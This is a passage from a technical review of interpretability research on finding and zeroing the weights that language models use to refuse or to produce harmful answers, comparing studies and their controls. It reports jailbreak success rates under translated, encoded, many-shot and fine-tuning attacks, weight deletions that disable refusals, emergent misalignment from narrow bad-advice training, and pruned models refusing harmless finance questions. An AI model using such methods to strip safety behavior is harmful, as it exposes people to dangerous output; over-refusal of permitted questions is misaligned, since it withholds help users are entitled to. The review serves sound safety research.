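In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the leading quarter of the directions accounted for more of the increase in both mathematics accuracy and harmfulness than a random quarter did. Mathematics accuracy rose from 47% to 53% with the leading directions and to 50% with random ones. Harmfulness, on a five-point scale, rose from 1.55 to 1.80 with the leading directions and to 1.66 with random ones. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the leading directions have a strong effect on behavior in general, so moving along them changes whatever behavior the training data encourage.

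The results for Llama-2-7B, the base of one of the models Wei and colleagues studied, were less even. The leading half of the directions accounted for about 52% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 21% for a random half. For mathematics, the leading half accounted for about 60% of the change and a random half for about 50%. Harmful change seems somewhat concentrated in the leading directions, although they also accounted for much of the mathematical change.

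Ponkshe and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along the leading directions. Harmfulness and mathematics accuracy fell together. They also compared the main directions of the changes produced by different kinds of training. The change from harmful training overlapped most with the change from mathematics training. If harmful training and the original safety training acted on a shared safety subspace, one would expect their changes to overlap most with each other.

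Ponkshe and colleagues' negative result is compatible with Wei and colleagues' positive one. Each direction applies to every column of a matrix in the same way, so a scattered set of single weights can't be written as a few such directions. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured where later training has its effects, whereas Wei and colleagues measured what breaks when weights are missing. Wei and colleagues did isolate some directions, using the model's outputs on refusals and ordinary tasks. Removing them from the 7B model raised attack success on standard prompts to about 70% with accuracy at 57% to 59%, a better trade-off than removing single weights gave.

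### Scoring with a judge

SNIP measures the effect on the probability of a fixed reply, but a model can refuse in many different words. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, instead let the model write its own replies to harmful requests and had a second model, the judge, estimate the probability that each reply was safe. Their score for a weight is

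σ × |gradient of the average safety probability|

where σ is a standard deviation of weight values. It stands in for how far the weight is likely to move, so unlike SNIP, the score does not estimate the effect of deletion. Computing the gradient also requires an approximation, because a reply consists of separate tokens and has no smooth path from one to the next.

Qi and colleagues tested the ranking by adding random noise to the highest-scoring weights. They counted an attack as successful only if GPT-4o judged that the reply fully carried out the harmful request, so nonsense replies did not count. The results below are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a benchmark of harmful requests, with noise on 1% of the weights.

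| Choice of weights | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No noise | 15.3% |
| Random | 15.6% |
| Wanda | 36.8% |
| SNIP | 37.6% |
| Qi and colleagues' score | 59.1% |

The new score also came first in every other model they tested. But the comparison doesn't show that SNIP and Wanda are worse at the task Wei and colleagues used them for. Those scores estimate the effect of deleting a weight, whereas noise moves it by a random amount in either direction. Qi and colleagues also ran SNIP and Wanda without subtracting the weights that matter for ordinary tasks, and they reported only attack success for this comparison. A set of weights that matters for everything could score well on that measure, as long as the damaged model could still write a complete harmful answer.

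They then trained only the top 1% of weights in base models that had not gone through safety training. In Llama-3-8B, this reduced attack success from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% reduced it to 32.7%, and training every weight reduced it to 4.0%. This is good evidence that changing the selected weights is an efficient way to teach a model to refuse, but it doesn't show that existing refusal behavior depends on them, since these models had little of it to begin with.

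Their freezing experiment was much stricter than Wei and colleagues'. They trained only the 10% of weights with the lowest safety scores and froze the other 90%. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned to classify news articles this way, attacks on it succeeded 15.8% of the time, up from 15.0% before training. When they trained a random 10% instead, the rate was 25.4%. Both versions learned the task about equally well. The ranking therefore helps identify weights that one can train safely, but as in compression, this evidence comes from the bottom of the ranking.

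### Languages and brain recordings

Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach outside safety in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*. They studied whether language models handle different languages with shared or separate weights, and whether the same pattern holds in the human brain.

In one study, researchers trained six models separately on novels in English, Chinese and French, and scored each weight by its size times the sum of its absolute gradients during training. The weights with the highest total score across the three languages formed a shared "core". To find the weights specific to one language, they converted the scores to percentile ranks, then took each weight's rank in that language and subtracted the higher of its ranks in the other two. They zeroed the top 1% of weights in each ranking.

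Cui and colleagues compared the damaged models with brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in their native language. They fitted a linear model to predict activity at each point in the brain from a language model's final-layer activations, then measured how well the predictions correlated with held-out scans.

Removing the core lowered this correlation by 60%. It also raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model that gave every token in its vocabulary an equal chance would have a perplexity of roughly 150,000, so the damaged model predicted text far worse than uniform guessing would. Cui and colleagues compared the core with randomly chosen weights, but they acknowledge that general corruption could still explain part of the drop in correlation. They suggest comparing sets of weights whose removal damages the model's text predictions equally.

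The language-specific results are more informative. Zeroing the weights selected for one language weakened the predictions of brain recordings most for native speakers of that language. Zeroing the English or French weights also weakened predictions for speakers of the other language more than for Chinese speakers, which fits the closer relationship between English and French. The other languages served as the preservation set. They matched the target language more closely than general instructions match refusals, because all three datasets consisted of novels and the model's task was always to predict the next word. The brain recordings also provided a separate test, since they weren't used to choose the weights.

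The match was still imperfect. The Chinese texts included classical novels such as *Dream of the Red Chamber*, while the English ones were *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, so a weight could look specific to Chinese because it helps with the subject or period. Subtracting ranks can also favor a weight of middling importance over one that is very important for French but also important for the other languages. A weight at the 60th percentile for French and the 10th for the others gets a difference of 50 points, while a weight at the 99.9th percentile for French and the 95th for the others gets 4.9. And because the method always takes the top 1% of the differences, it would return a list of "French" weights even if the model had no weights specific to French.

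## Zeroing the selected weights and comparing with controls

A high score only makes a weight a candidate, so the evidence that a behavior depends on the selected weights has to come from zeroing them. Orgad and colleagues ran the most thorough tests, on harmful compliance, meaning useful answers to harmful requests once an attacker has got past the model's refusals. They call their method Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP), and Shapira and colleagues applied it to sycophancy.

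### From scores to a deletion

Orgad and colleagues worked mainly with three chat models: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the 14- and 32-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. They disabled refusals in a copy of each model, collected its answers to 412 harmful requests, and computed signed scores on those answers. They used 412 ordinary instructions as the preservation set and scored it with absolute values.

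For Llama, they took the top 0.004% of weights for harmful answers and excluded any that were also in the top 0.07% for ordinary tasks. They deleted roughly 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. If Llama's set was in this range, most of its top weights for harmful answers were excluded because they also ranked high on ordinary tasks. The deleted sets are thousands of times smaller than the 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues removed to stop refusals.

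They used another 100 harmful requests to choose the cut-offs. Among the settings that brought harmfulness below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they took the one with the best accuracy on trivia questions. If no setting did, they took the least harmful one that kept at least 90% of the trivia accuracy.

### Harmfulness after the deletion

The main tests used 150 requests from a different benchmark, covering malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. A classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1 for willingness and for specific, relevant information. The classifier gives nonsense a low score, unlike a search for refusal phrases.

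The table shows average harmfulness before and after the deletion under five kinds of attack. The last row uses a different set of 400 requests.

| Attack | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated requests with an added instruction | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Optimized added text | 0.281 → 0.002 | Attack failed | Attack failed |
| Encoded requests | Model can't decode them | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
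| Further training on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |
| 256 examples of compliance in the prompt | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |

Most of these drops are large, but they may have occurred because the model became less able to write harmful answers or because it refuses more often. Refusals did increase. Without any attack, Llama refused 85% of harmful requests before the deletion and 99% after it.

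The more informative test therefore disabled refusals and supplied the first words of a compliant reply. Under these conditions, the deletion lowered Llama's harmfulness score from about 0.67 to 0.35. The two Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46 after the deletion, while their intact versions scored about 0.65 on the requests used to choose cut-offs. So the deletion impairs the harmful answers themselves, but two of the three models kept a good part of their ability to produce them.

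Under the same attack, harmfulness in Llama fell more on the requests used for choosing cut-offs than on the new requests. It fell by 82% with a loss of at most five points of trivia accuracy and by 97% with a loss of at most ten, compared with about 48% on the new requests. The supplied first words also came from a different source in the two tests, so the gap isn't due only to the new requests, but 48% is the better estimate of how much this deletion reduces harmfulness on harmful requests in general.

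When the damaged models could not refuse, they often wrote repetitive or incoherent text. Their answers to trivia questions stayed as coherent as before, so the deletion had not damaged their writing in general.

### The cost to ordinary abilities

Orgad and colleagues tested mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, and describe these abilities as largely intact. Instruction following declined most. Llama's accuracy on trivia fell from 68% to 64%. On a group of reasoning tests, Llama's average fell from 63% to 58% and Qwen 14B's from 66% to 62%. If these are the six tests that Wei and colleagues used, where guessing gives 37.5%, Llama lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing and Qwen 14B lost about a seventh. These losses are small compared with the drop in harmfulness, but large given that only one weight in 100,000 was zeroed.

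Standard benchmarks did not detect a larger side effect. The researchers wrote harmless questions about personal finance, a subject close to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those for advice on insider trading. Llama refused 2.3% of these questions before the deletion and 70.1% after it. Its share of long answers fell from 86.4% to 12.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of the questions, but the share of responses that began with an apology rose from 0% to 73% for the 14B model and from 0% to 46% for the 32B model.

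Orgad and colleagues say their account predicts this spillover, because the weights are tied to topics the model has learned to refuse. That is plausible, but it means that, at least in Llama, the weights are not specific to harmful requests. Deleting them affects a wider range of sensitive subjects that includes such requests.

### Transfer between types of harm

If each type of harm had its own weights, zeroing the weights for malware would not affect the model's ability to write hate speech. To test this, Orgad and colleagues scored weights on one type of request, zeroed the selected weights, and tested the model on another type. They first removed calibration requests that belonged to both types, such as one for malware that steals personal data. They also disabled refusals, so a general rise in refusing can't explain the results.

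Zeroing the weights selected for one type of harm substantially reduced harmful answers of nearly every other type. The selected sets also overlapped. The sets for malware and physical harm shared many weights, but each shared almost none with a set selected for trivia answers.

The transfer is good evidence against a separate store of weights for each type of harm, but weaker evidence that the shared weights are related to harm. The calibration answers for malware and physical harm are probably alike in other ways, since both tend to be long, confident, step-by-step guides on forbidden subjects. Trivia answers are a few words long, so a low overlap with trivia doesn't show whether the shared weights are related to harm or to these other features. The preservation set should exclude some weights for writing guides in general from the selection, but the financial questions show that it did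 not protect harmless answers on sensitive subjects.

### Aligned and base models

A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained to be a helpful and cautious assistant. Orgad and colleagues asked whether that later training makes the weights for harmful answers easier to separate from the rest. They tried many cut-offs on each model and recorded the largest drop in harmfulness they could get while trivia accuracy fell by no more than five points.

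| Model | Drop with the reply started | Drop with refusals also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 47.5% | |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 92.2% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 93.5% | |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 96.3% | 95.2% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 18.3% | |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 65.5% | 12.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B, base | 37.1% | |
| OLMo-3-7B, trained on example answers | 82.4% | 38.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B, then trained on preferences | 98.0% | 83.1% |

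The contrast for Llama is large, and most of it remains when the chat model can't refuse. OLMo is more informative because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of its training. After training on example answers, the deletion worked mostly by making the model refuse, and the drop shrank to 38.5% once refusals were disabled. After the next stage, which trained the model to prefer better answers, the drop remained even with refusals disabled. Mistral's chat model had no explicit safety training, and its drop did not persist once refusals were disabled.

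The Qwen base models are an exception, because they separated almost as well as their chat versions. The 32B pair was similarly close, at 93.4% and 94.0%. Orgad and colleagues point out that these base models already refused or added warnings in 40% to 48% of replies, which suggests they had some safety training. But a middle checkpoint of OLMo did so in 45% of replies, and its harmfulness fell by only 46.4%, so early exposure to refusals can't be the whole explanation.

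They also report a correlation of 0.66 between the drop in harmfulness and the rise in refusals after the deletion. The correlation is partly a result of the scoring, since a refusal gets a harmfulness score near zero. Later checkpoints have also had more training of every kind, so a controlled experiment would have to continue one model's training with and without the safety data, as the researchers acknowledge.

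### Producing harm and recognizing it

A model that can't write malware might still be able to explain why malware is dangerous. Orgad and colleagues tested this by asking the models to say whether a request was harmful, or to explain why it was. The pruned models usually refused to answer. Qwen 14B, for instance, refused to explain the harm in 99% of cases, compared with 1% before pruning. The researchers therefore supplied the first words of an answer, and the table shows the results obtained this way.

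| Measure | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen 14B before | Qwen 14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers, 0 to 1 | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Quality of explanations, 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

The ability to produce harmful answers clearly suffered more than the ability to recognize them, but "intact" overstates what remained. Llama now labeled about a third of harmless requests harmful, so its perfect score on harmful ones partly reflects a greater tendency to label requests harmful. Qwen's explanations got worse by 1.1 points, nearly as much as the 1.3 points they lost when the researchers instead deleted the weights that scored highest for explaining harm.

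They also deleted weights that support refusing, which made the models comply with harmful requests. Deleting one set stops harmful answers and leaves refusals, while deleting the other does the opposite. This pattern, called a double dissociation, is not a safe sign of separate systems in a network, though neuropsychologists often read it that way in their own field. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites work from 1993 in which graded damage to a small network produced a double dissociation although the network had no separate modules.

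### Misbehavior that spreads after training

Training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice can make it behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Orgad and colleagues used three kinds of training data: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports. They trained a model on 5,000 examples, had it answer 1,000 other prompts, and used those answers to score the original model's weights. They then set the highest-scoring weights in the original model to zero and trained it on the same 5,000 examples.

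Zeroing the selected weights reduced misbehavior on unrelated questions in every model and domain. After training on risky financial advice, for example, an intact model suggested street racing to a bored user, while the pruned model suggested daydreaming about big changes in life. The pruned models still learned to give the bad advice they were trained on as well as intact ones did, so zeroing the weights had not stopped them from learning. Zeroing weights chosen for one domain often reduced misbehavior in another, while zeroing random weights had no effect.

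Here the deletion comes before training, so "depends on" has a different meaning. The result shows that training spreads misbehavior less when it starts without these weights. Testing whether a model that already misbehaves depends on them would require deleting them after training.

An earlier abstract of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* used the compact set of weights for harmful answers to explain emergent misalignment. A control in the later version counts against this explanation. Deleting those weights before the training that causes emergent misalignment reduced it only occasionally, and much less than deleting the weights chosen for emergent misalignment. The revised paper treats harmful answers and emergent misalignment as distinct problems.

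### What each control rules out

For the random control, Orgad and colleagues sorted the selected weights of each matrix into 20 bands by magnitude and randomly drew the same number of unselected weights from each band. Deleting the randomly drawn weights changed neither harmfulness nor ordinary performance in any of the three models. So the effect of deleting the selected weights is not due to their number, their magnitude or the matrices they are in.

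Comparing with random weights is still a weak test, because zeroing almost any small random set does nothing. The researchers say they expected this result. *BERT Busters* (2021) found that disabling fewer than 0.001% of the weights in BERT, an older language model, badly damaged its general command of language, while disabling an equal number of random ones had almost no effect. Those weights would pass the test for any behavior that involves language. Matching the random weights for magnitude helps only a little, since Subramanian and colleagues found that zeroing even the largest weights can change nothing. In Orgad and colleagues' case, the evidence against general damage comes from the ordinary tasks, not the random weights.

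The control with the next-ranked weights is harder to pass. The researchers kept the top weights and deleted the same number ranked just below them. Harmfulness fell again, but less than when they deleted the top weights. The two deletions had similar effects when the attack only wrote the start of the reply, and differed more when it also disabled refusals. The gap was modest in Llama and large in the Qwen models.

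This result shows that the order at the very top of a ranking carries information, which few studies test directly and compression never checks. But the boundary of the set is arbitrary. Weights just outside it also support harmful answers, so the behavior's dependence on weights seems to decline gradually down the ranking. In the Qwen models, zeroing the next-ranked set also did less damage to ordinary tasks, so its smaller effect on harmful answers may partly reflect a weaker intervention overall. Zeroing more of the next-ranked weights, until the damage to ordinary tasks was equal, would show whether the top-ranked weights affect harmful answers more selectively.

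As a third control, the researchers tested whether the method would find a separable set of weights for any capability. They scored weights on answers to 1,000 trivia questions and zeroed the highest-scoring ones at many cut-offs. In all three models, harmfulness fell roughly in step with factual accuracy, so they could not remove factual knowledge without also reducing harmfulness. The method therefore doesn't always find a separable set.

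Factual knowledge could easily fail this test, however, because harmful answers need facts and the classifier rewards specific information. A model that forgets facts should therefore score lower on harmfulness even if the two abilities use different weights. A fairer comparison would use a narrower behavior, such as writing recipes or declining invitations. If B-TAP could remove those just as cleanly, we could infer little about harm or safety training from separability.

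### Deleting another behavior's weights

A set that the same method selects for a different behavior is a stronger control than any random set. Li and Subramani (2026) show in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* how much the choice of control can matter. They studied five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and used two methods to select the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered for each task. On most tasks, deleting the task's own set hurt performance more than deleting random components of the same number and type.

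Yet deleting another task's set lowered accuracy nearly as much. With one selection method, deleting a task's own set lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than deleting the other tasks' sets did on average, and with the other method by 5.4 points more. Anyone who had used only the random control would have concluded that each task relied on its own part of the model. The gaps were much larger for single neurons, at 29.4 and 26.8 points. This is encouraging for work on single weights, which are even smaller units, although Li and Subramani did not test them.

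In one of a few such comparisons, Orgad and colleagues deleted the weights in Llama that scored highest for explaining why a request is harmful. The model then refused only 23% of harmful requests, but its answers had a harmfulness of 0.03 because they had become incoherent. Its trivia accuracy fell only from 68% to 67%. Someone who looked only at harmfulness and trivia could have presented these as the weights for harmful answers. The difference shows in the coherence of answers to harmful requests, which was 0.23 out of 1, compared with 0.69 after deleting the weights chosen for harmful answers.

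### Necessary, within limits

Orgad and colleagues claim that the weights they selected are necessary for harmful compliance. Zeroing them lowered Llama's harmfulness with refusals disabled to 0.35, not to zero, so they are necessary only to a degree. That degree also depends on the prompt. The table shows Llama's harmfulness when the attacker puts examples of compliance before the request.

| Examples in the prompt | 0 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
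|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.080 | 0.133 | 0.136 | 0.218 | 0.303 | 0.429 | 0.425 |
| Weights deleted | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.078 | 0.245 | 0.282 | 0.276 | 0.239 |

With four examples, deleting the selected weights nearly eliminated harmful answers. With 16, the damaged model was no safer than the intact one, and the difference at 32 is within the noise. One explanation is that the examples activate another route to the same answers, which the calibration data never activated. Neither Qwen model showed this pattern, and both stayed below 0.05 at every length.

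The selected weights are also necessary as a set. In Qwen 14B, with refusals disabled and the reply started, deleting the selected weights in only the first half of the layers left harmfulness at 0.70, and deleting those in only the second half left it at 0.63. Deleting all of them reduced it to 0.13. Deleting either half alone had little effect, as one would expect if each half can stand in for the other. For refusal, however, deleting the selected weights in just five to seven consecutive layers allowed as much harmful output as deleting them throughout the model.

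Further training can undo most of the effect. After training on 30 harmful examples, the damaged models again produced answers that the classifier rated as harmful, so most of the underlying knowledge must have survived. The classifier's scores overstate the recovery, however. When asked to design a tool for writing fake reviews, intact Llama gave a full specification after the same training and scored 0.95, while the damaged version described the tool in one sentence and still scored 0.81. A second language model, which judged how useful the answers would be to a malicious person, gave the damaged models lower ratings. The training may have rebuilt the deleted weights or compensated for their loss with other weights, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

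The selected weights are not sufficient on their own. When the researchers kept only those weights and zeroed the rest, the model collapsed, as expected. *Weight Patching* (2026) describes a fairer test of sufficiency, which uses a base version and a specialized version of the same model. The experimenter copies the selected weights from the specialized version into the base version and measures how much of the missing internal signal returns. To test refusal, one could copy a chat model's refusal weights into its base model and see whether the base model starts to refuse. Harmful compliance is harder to test this way because base models already comply.

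### Is zero a fair replacement?

Every deletion replaces the old value with another, and the choice of replacement can affect the result. Most of the debate concerns activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) objects that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation and can push a model far outside its usual range. If an activation is normally between 9 and 11, setting it to 0 gives the rest of the network an input it has never received. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) makes the same point about networks trained without randomly switching off layers.

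The usual alternatives to zeroing an activation are replacing it with its average or with its value on a different input. Both remove what varies from input to input and keep what is constant. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares these with using a constant that the experimenter optimizes.

How much the choice of replacement value matters depends on the test. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only a small set of components and replaced all the others. The model still made its original prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in 3% when it was a value from another input. Zero gave the better result because it also removed components that had worked against the prediction, not because of the components the test kept. In another of the paper's measurements, the results for the three replacements were within seven points of each other. Gong and colleagues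 likewise found that their ranking of backup heads held up under four replacements.

Zero is a more natural value for a single weight, because the weights in a trained matrix usually cluster around zero. Roll and colleagues zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix at a time, in five models with about a billion weights each, then repeated the experiment using the weights' average instead of zero. The pattern of language errors was similar. This is reassuring, but not surprising if the average was close to zero.

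A weight can make a large contribution even if it has nothing to do with harm, so zeroing it can still do damage. Suppose a weight of 0.5 receives an input that always lies between 9 and 11. It adds between 4.5 and 5.5 to its row's output, which is a constant 5 plus a variation of up to 0.5 either way. Only the variation might carry information about the request, but setting the weight to zero also removes the constant. If later layers rely on that constant, removing it will do damage.

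An easy check is to add 5 back to the row's output after zeroing the weight, so that only the variation is removed. If harmful answers return, they depended on the constant and not on the information in the variation. The check matters most for weights on the few very large inputs found in language models. Neither Orgad and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues report it.

Even with a perfect replacement value, deleting part of a model shows how the model behaves without that part, which does not necessarily show what the part normally does. Roll and colleagues therefore treat their deletions as stress tests.

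### Controls that are still missing

In their most telling test, Orgad and colleagues deleted two sets of weights, one to disable refusals and one to impair harmful answers. In their comparison of aligned and base models, however, they measured trivia accuracy with only the second set deleted. The two deletions may do more damage together than separately, which could partly explain why the models wrote nonsense in response to harmful requests. Running the ordinary tests with both sets deleted would show whether it does, especially if the tests included long answers.

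Long answers matter because a slightly damaged model could pass multiple-choice tests but fail to write a detailed guide. The closest match to the harmful guides would be harmless guides on related subjects, such as how locks work or how to store dangerous chemicals safely, with both scored the same way for specific and useful content.

A better random control would match the selected weights in the damage caused by removing them as well as in magnitude, much as Cui and colleagues suggested for their own study. The experimenter would draw weights at random from those that matter for ordinary text and zero enough of them to lower Llama's scores on the reasoning tests by the same five points. If harmfulness under attack then fell as far as it did with the selected weights, that would mean the ability to produce harmful answers is fragile and is lost early under any damage.

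The random control also doesn't compare weights within the same row or column, as the stricter shuffling check does. Orgad and colleagues chose not to match their random weights by row because they considered the choice of neuron part of what they were testing. That choice is reasonable for the claim that the selected set matters, but not for the claim that the individual weights in it matter.

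## Whether the selected weights are stable and specific to the behavior

Suppose zeroing a certain set of weights stops a model from refusing, but repeating the procedure with different harmful requests selects a different set. Even if both sets pass every deletion test, neither is *the* set of weights that refusing depends on. A set can also be mislabeled, because weights selected using examples of refusals may matter for something broader that refusals involve.

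### Ten datasets, ten lists of weights

Li and colleagues tested whether four published methods find the same "safety region" when the harmful requests change. For SNIP and Wanda, they followed Wei and colleagues' procedure on four chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights. They prepared ten datasets of 128 harmful requests, each request paired with a short refusal. One dataset came from the benchmark Wei and colleagues used, and the other nine were samples from a different public collection. For each dataset, they selected the top-scoring weights in each matrix, with cut-offs between 1% and 9%.

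They compared the lists by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights in all ten lists divided by the number in at least one. IoU ranges from 0, when no weight is in all ten lists, to 1, when the lists are identical. They then removed from every list the weights that also scored high on ordinary instructions and recomputed the IoU.

| Method | What it selects | IoU | IoU after subtraction |
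|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small matrices added by training | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

NLSR has the lowest overlap. It trains two small extra matrices to make a model safer, then selects their largest weights. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so two training runs could change the model in the same way but end with different individual weights. This could explain part of the low overlap.

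The fourth method, SafeLayer, identifies a block of consecutive layers. Its first step finds the middle layers where a model's activations begin to differ between harmful and ordinary requests. This step gave similar results on all ten datasets. The second step sets the block's exact boundary by scaling the layers up or down and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original refusal counts for this step, and the boundary changed with the set of questions used.

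### Reading a ten-way overlap

Li and colleagues conclude that current methods fail to find a stable region that doesn't depend on the dataset. The SNIP lists overlap more than their especially low IoU figures suggest, because IoU across ten lists is a strict measure.

If each of the ten lists held a random 1% of the weights, a given weight would have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of being in all of them. Even a model with seven billion weights would almost certainly have no weight that appeared in all ten.

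With SNIP and a 1% cut-off, the IoU for Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.29. This doesn't mean that the lists share 29% of their weights. The table shows two ways ten lists of 100 weights could give the same IoU.

| The weights not in all ten lists | In all ten lists | Other weights | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is in only one list | 80 | 10 × 20 = 200 | 80/280 = 0.29 |
| Each is in nine lists | 31 | 10 × 69 ÷ 9 ≈ 77 | 31/108 = 0.29 |

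The common core makes up between 31% and 80% of each list, because a selected weight outside the core must be in at least one list and at most nine. In general, when ten lists of equal length have an IoU of I, the core's share of each list is between 10I/(9 + I) and 10I/(1 + 9I). For Wanda, with an IoU of 0.57 on the same model and cut-off, the range is 60% to 93%.

Two lists share 80 weights in the first row of the table and 92 in the second. Other arrangements give less overlap, but an average pair must share at least about 67 of its 100 weights for the ten-way IoU to reach 0.29, which corresponds to a pairwise IoU of at least 0.50. In Wei and colleagues' study of the same model, a refusal list and an ordinary-task list of equal length shared only 37% to 54% of their weights. The refusal lists resemble one another more than they resemble the lists for ordinary tasks, so the scores do reflect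 something that refusals have in common.

Nine of the ten datasets were also nearly interchangeable because they came from one large collection. This is clearest in the SafeNeuron results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, where Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time. Adding a sample from that collection last lowered the subtracted IoU by only 3.3%, while adding the original benchmark last lowered it by 23.7%, from about 0.25 to 0.19. Every pair of lists that included the original benchmark had an IoU at least 0.10 lower than any other pair. Lists from ten datasets with different sources might well overlap less than these did.

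Another experiment used datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as drugs or cybercrime. For SNIP and Wanda, the more similar two datasets were in meaning, the more their selected weights overlapped, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. These correlations are rough because five datasets give only ten pairs, and for SNIP on the 7B model they could be due to chance. The refusals were much alike in all the datasets, so any real difference between the selected weights must come largely from the requests, and "refusal weights" scored on drug requests partly reflect text about drugs.

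### Wanda's higher overlap

Wanda's lists repeated much better than SNIP's, but this doesn't mean Wanda better identifies the weights that refusal depends on. The magnitude score uses no data, so it would select the same weights for any behavior, with an IoU of 1 every time.

Wanda and SNIP both multiply the size of the weight, which is constant, by a quantity that depends on the data. Since they share the constant factor, Wanda's lists probably overlap more because of the other quantity. Wanda uses the inputs, a few of which are very large whatever the text, while SNIP uses gradients, which depend on the particular response. If the inputs vary less between datasets than the gradients do, Wanda's ranking changes less from one dataset to another.

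Removing the weights that matter for ordinary tasks from the lists gives some support for this explanation. With both cut-offs at 1% in Llama-2-7B-chat, this lowered Wanda's IoU by nearly half, from 0.57 to 0.31, and SNIP's by about a third, from 0.29 to 0.20. More of Wanda's agreement than SNIP's therefore seems to come from weights that score high on any text. Wanda's lists also varied with the kind of harm, so the data still matter to some extent. A direct test would score the weights on recipes and count how many of the "refusal" weights rank highly again.

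### Why subtraction lowers the overlap

Subtraction can lower the IoU even if the remaining common weights are as stable as before. If ten lists each contain the same 80 weights and 20 that appear in no other list, their IoU is 80/280, or 0.29. Subtracting 40 of the common weights because they also rank high on ordinary tasks lowers the IoU to 40/240, or 0.17. The other 40 common weights are still in all ten lists.

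If excluding the weights that matter for ordinary tasks had instead removed half of the common weights and half of the others, the IoU would still be 40/140, or 0.29. So the drop that Li and colleagues measured shows that weights in every refusal list are more likely to matter for ordinary tasks than weights in only a few of the lists. They interpret the drop as a sign that safety and general ability are entangled, which fits the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that weights specific to refusing are inherently unstable.

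Still, researchers identify and delete the weights that remain after subtraction, so the lower figures apply to their lists. Using different harmful requests would produce a noticeably different set.

Li and colleagues compared lists of weights without deleting them. If the weights found only in one list have the same function as those found only in the other, deleting either list could have the same effect. A low IoU would then matter little for predicting what a deletion does, but it would still matter a great deal for claims that refusal depends on one particular list.

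### Two sets of weights for refusing

Orgad and colleagues found two sets of weights whose deletion stops most refusals, one with about 2,600 times as many weights as the other. They selected the larger set using Wei and colleagues' set-difference method. For the smaller set, they computed signed scores on harmful answers and chose the weights predicted to suppress those answers.

They also tried the more obvious approach of computing signed scores on refusals and deleting the weights that supported them most, but this did not properly remove refusals. The small set of weights that did work was named for the effect of deleting it, rather than for the data used to score it.

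The table compares the effects of deleting each set. For the intact models, the researchers supplied the first words of the explanations and judgments.

| Measure | Llama 8B intact | Large set deleted | Small set deleted | Qwen 14B intact | Large set deleted | Small set deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 11% | 6% | 100% | 19% | 4% |
| Quality of explanations of harm, 1 to 5 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
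| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 18% | 63% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 63% | 39% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| Trivia accuracy | 68% | 63% | 67% | 69% | 64% | 69% |
| Perplexity on ordinary text | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.2 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Both deletions stop most refusals, so counting refusals alone would not distinguish the two sets, but their side effects differ. After losing the large set, Qwen wrote fluent but wrong explanations of why requests were harmful. For example, it called instructions for building a network of hijacked computers harmful because the project would be costly and slow. After losing the small set, the models tended to answer the harmful request instead of explaining what was wrong with it.

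Orgad and colleagues report that the two sets have an overlap of 0.02% in Llama, which they describe as near zero, but they don't define the measure there. It could be intersection over union (IoU). The large set is about 2,600 times the size of the small one, so their IoU would be only about 0.04% even if the large set contained all of the small one. An IoU of 0.02% would mean that about half of the small set is also in the large one. If 0.02% is instead the share of the small set that is also in the large one, the sets are almost completely separate. They would then overlap less than chance predicts, because a set containing 1% to 3% of a model's weights should include about 1% to 3% of any random small set.

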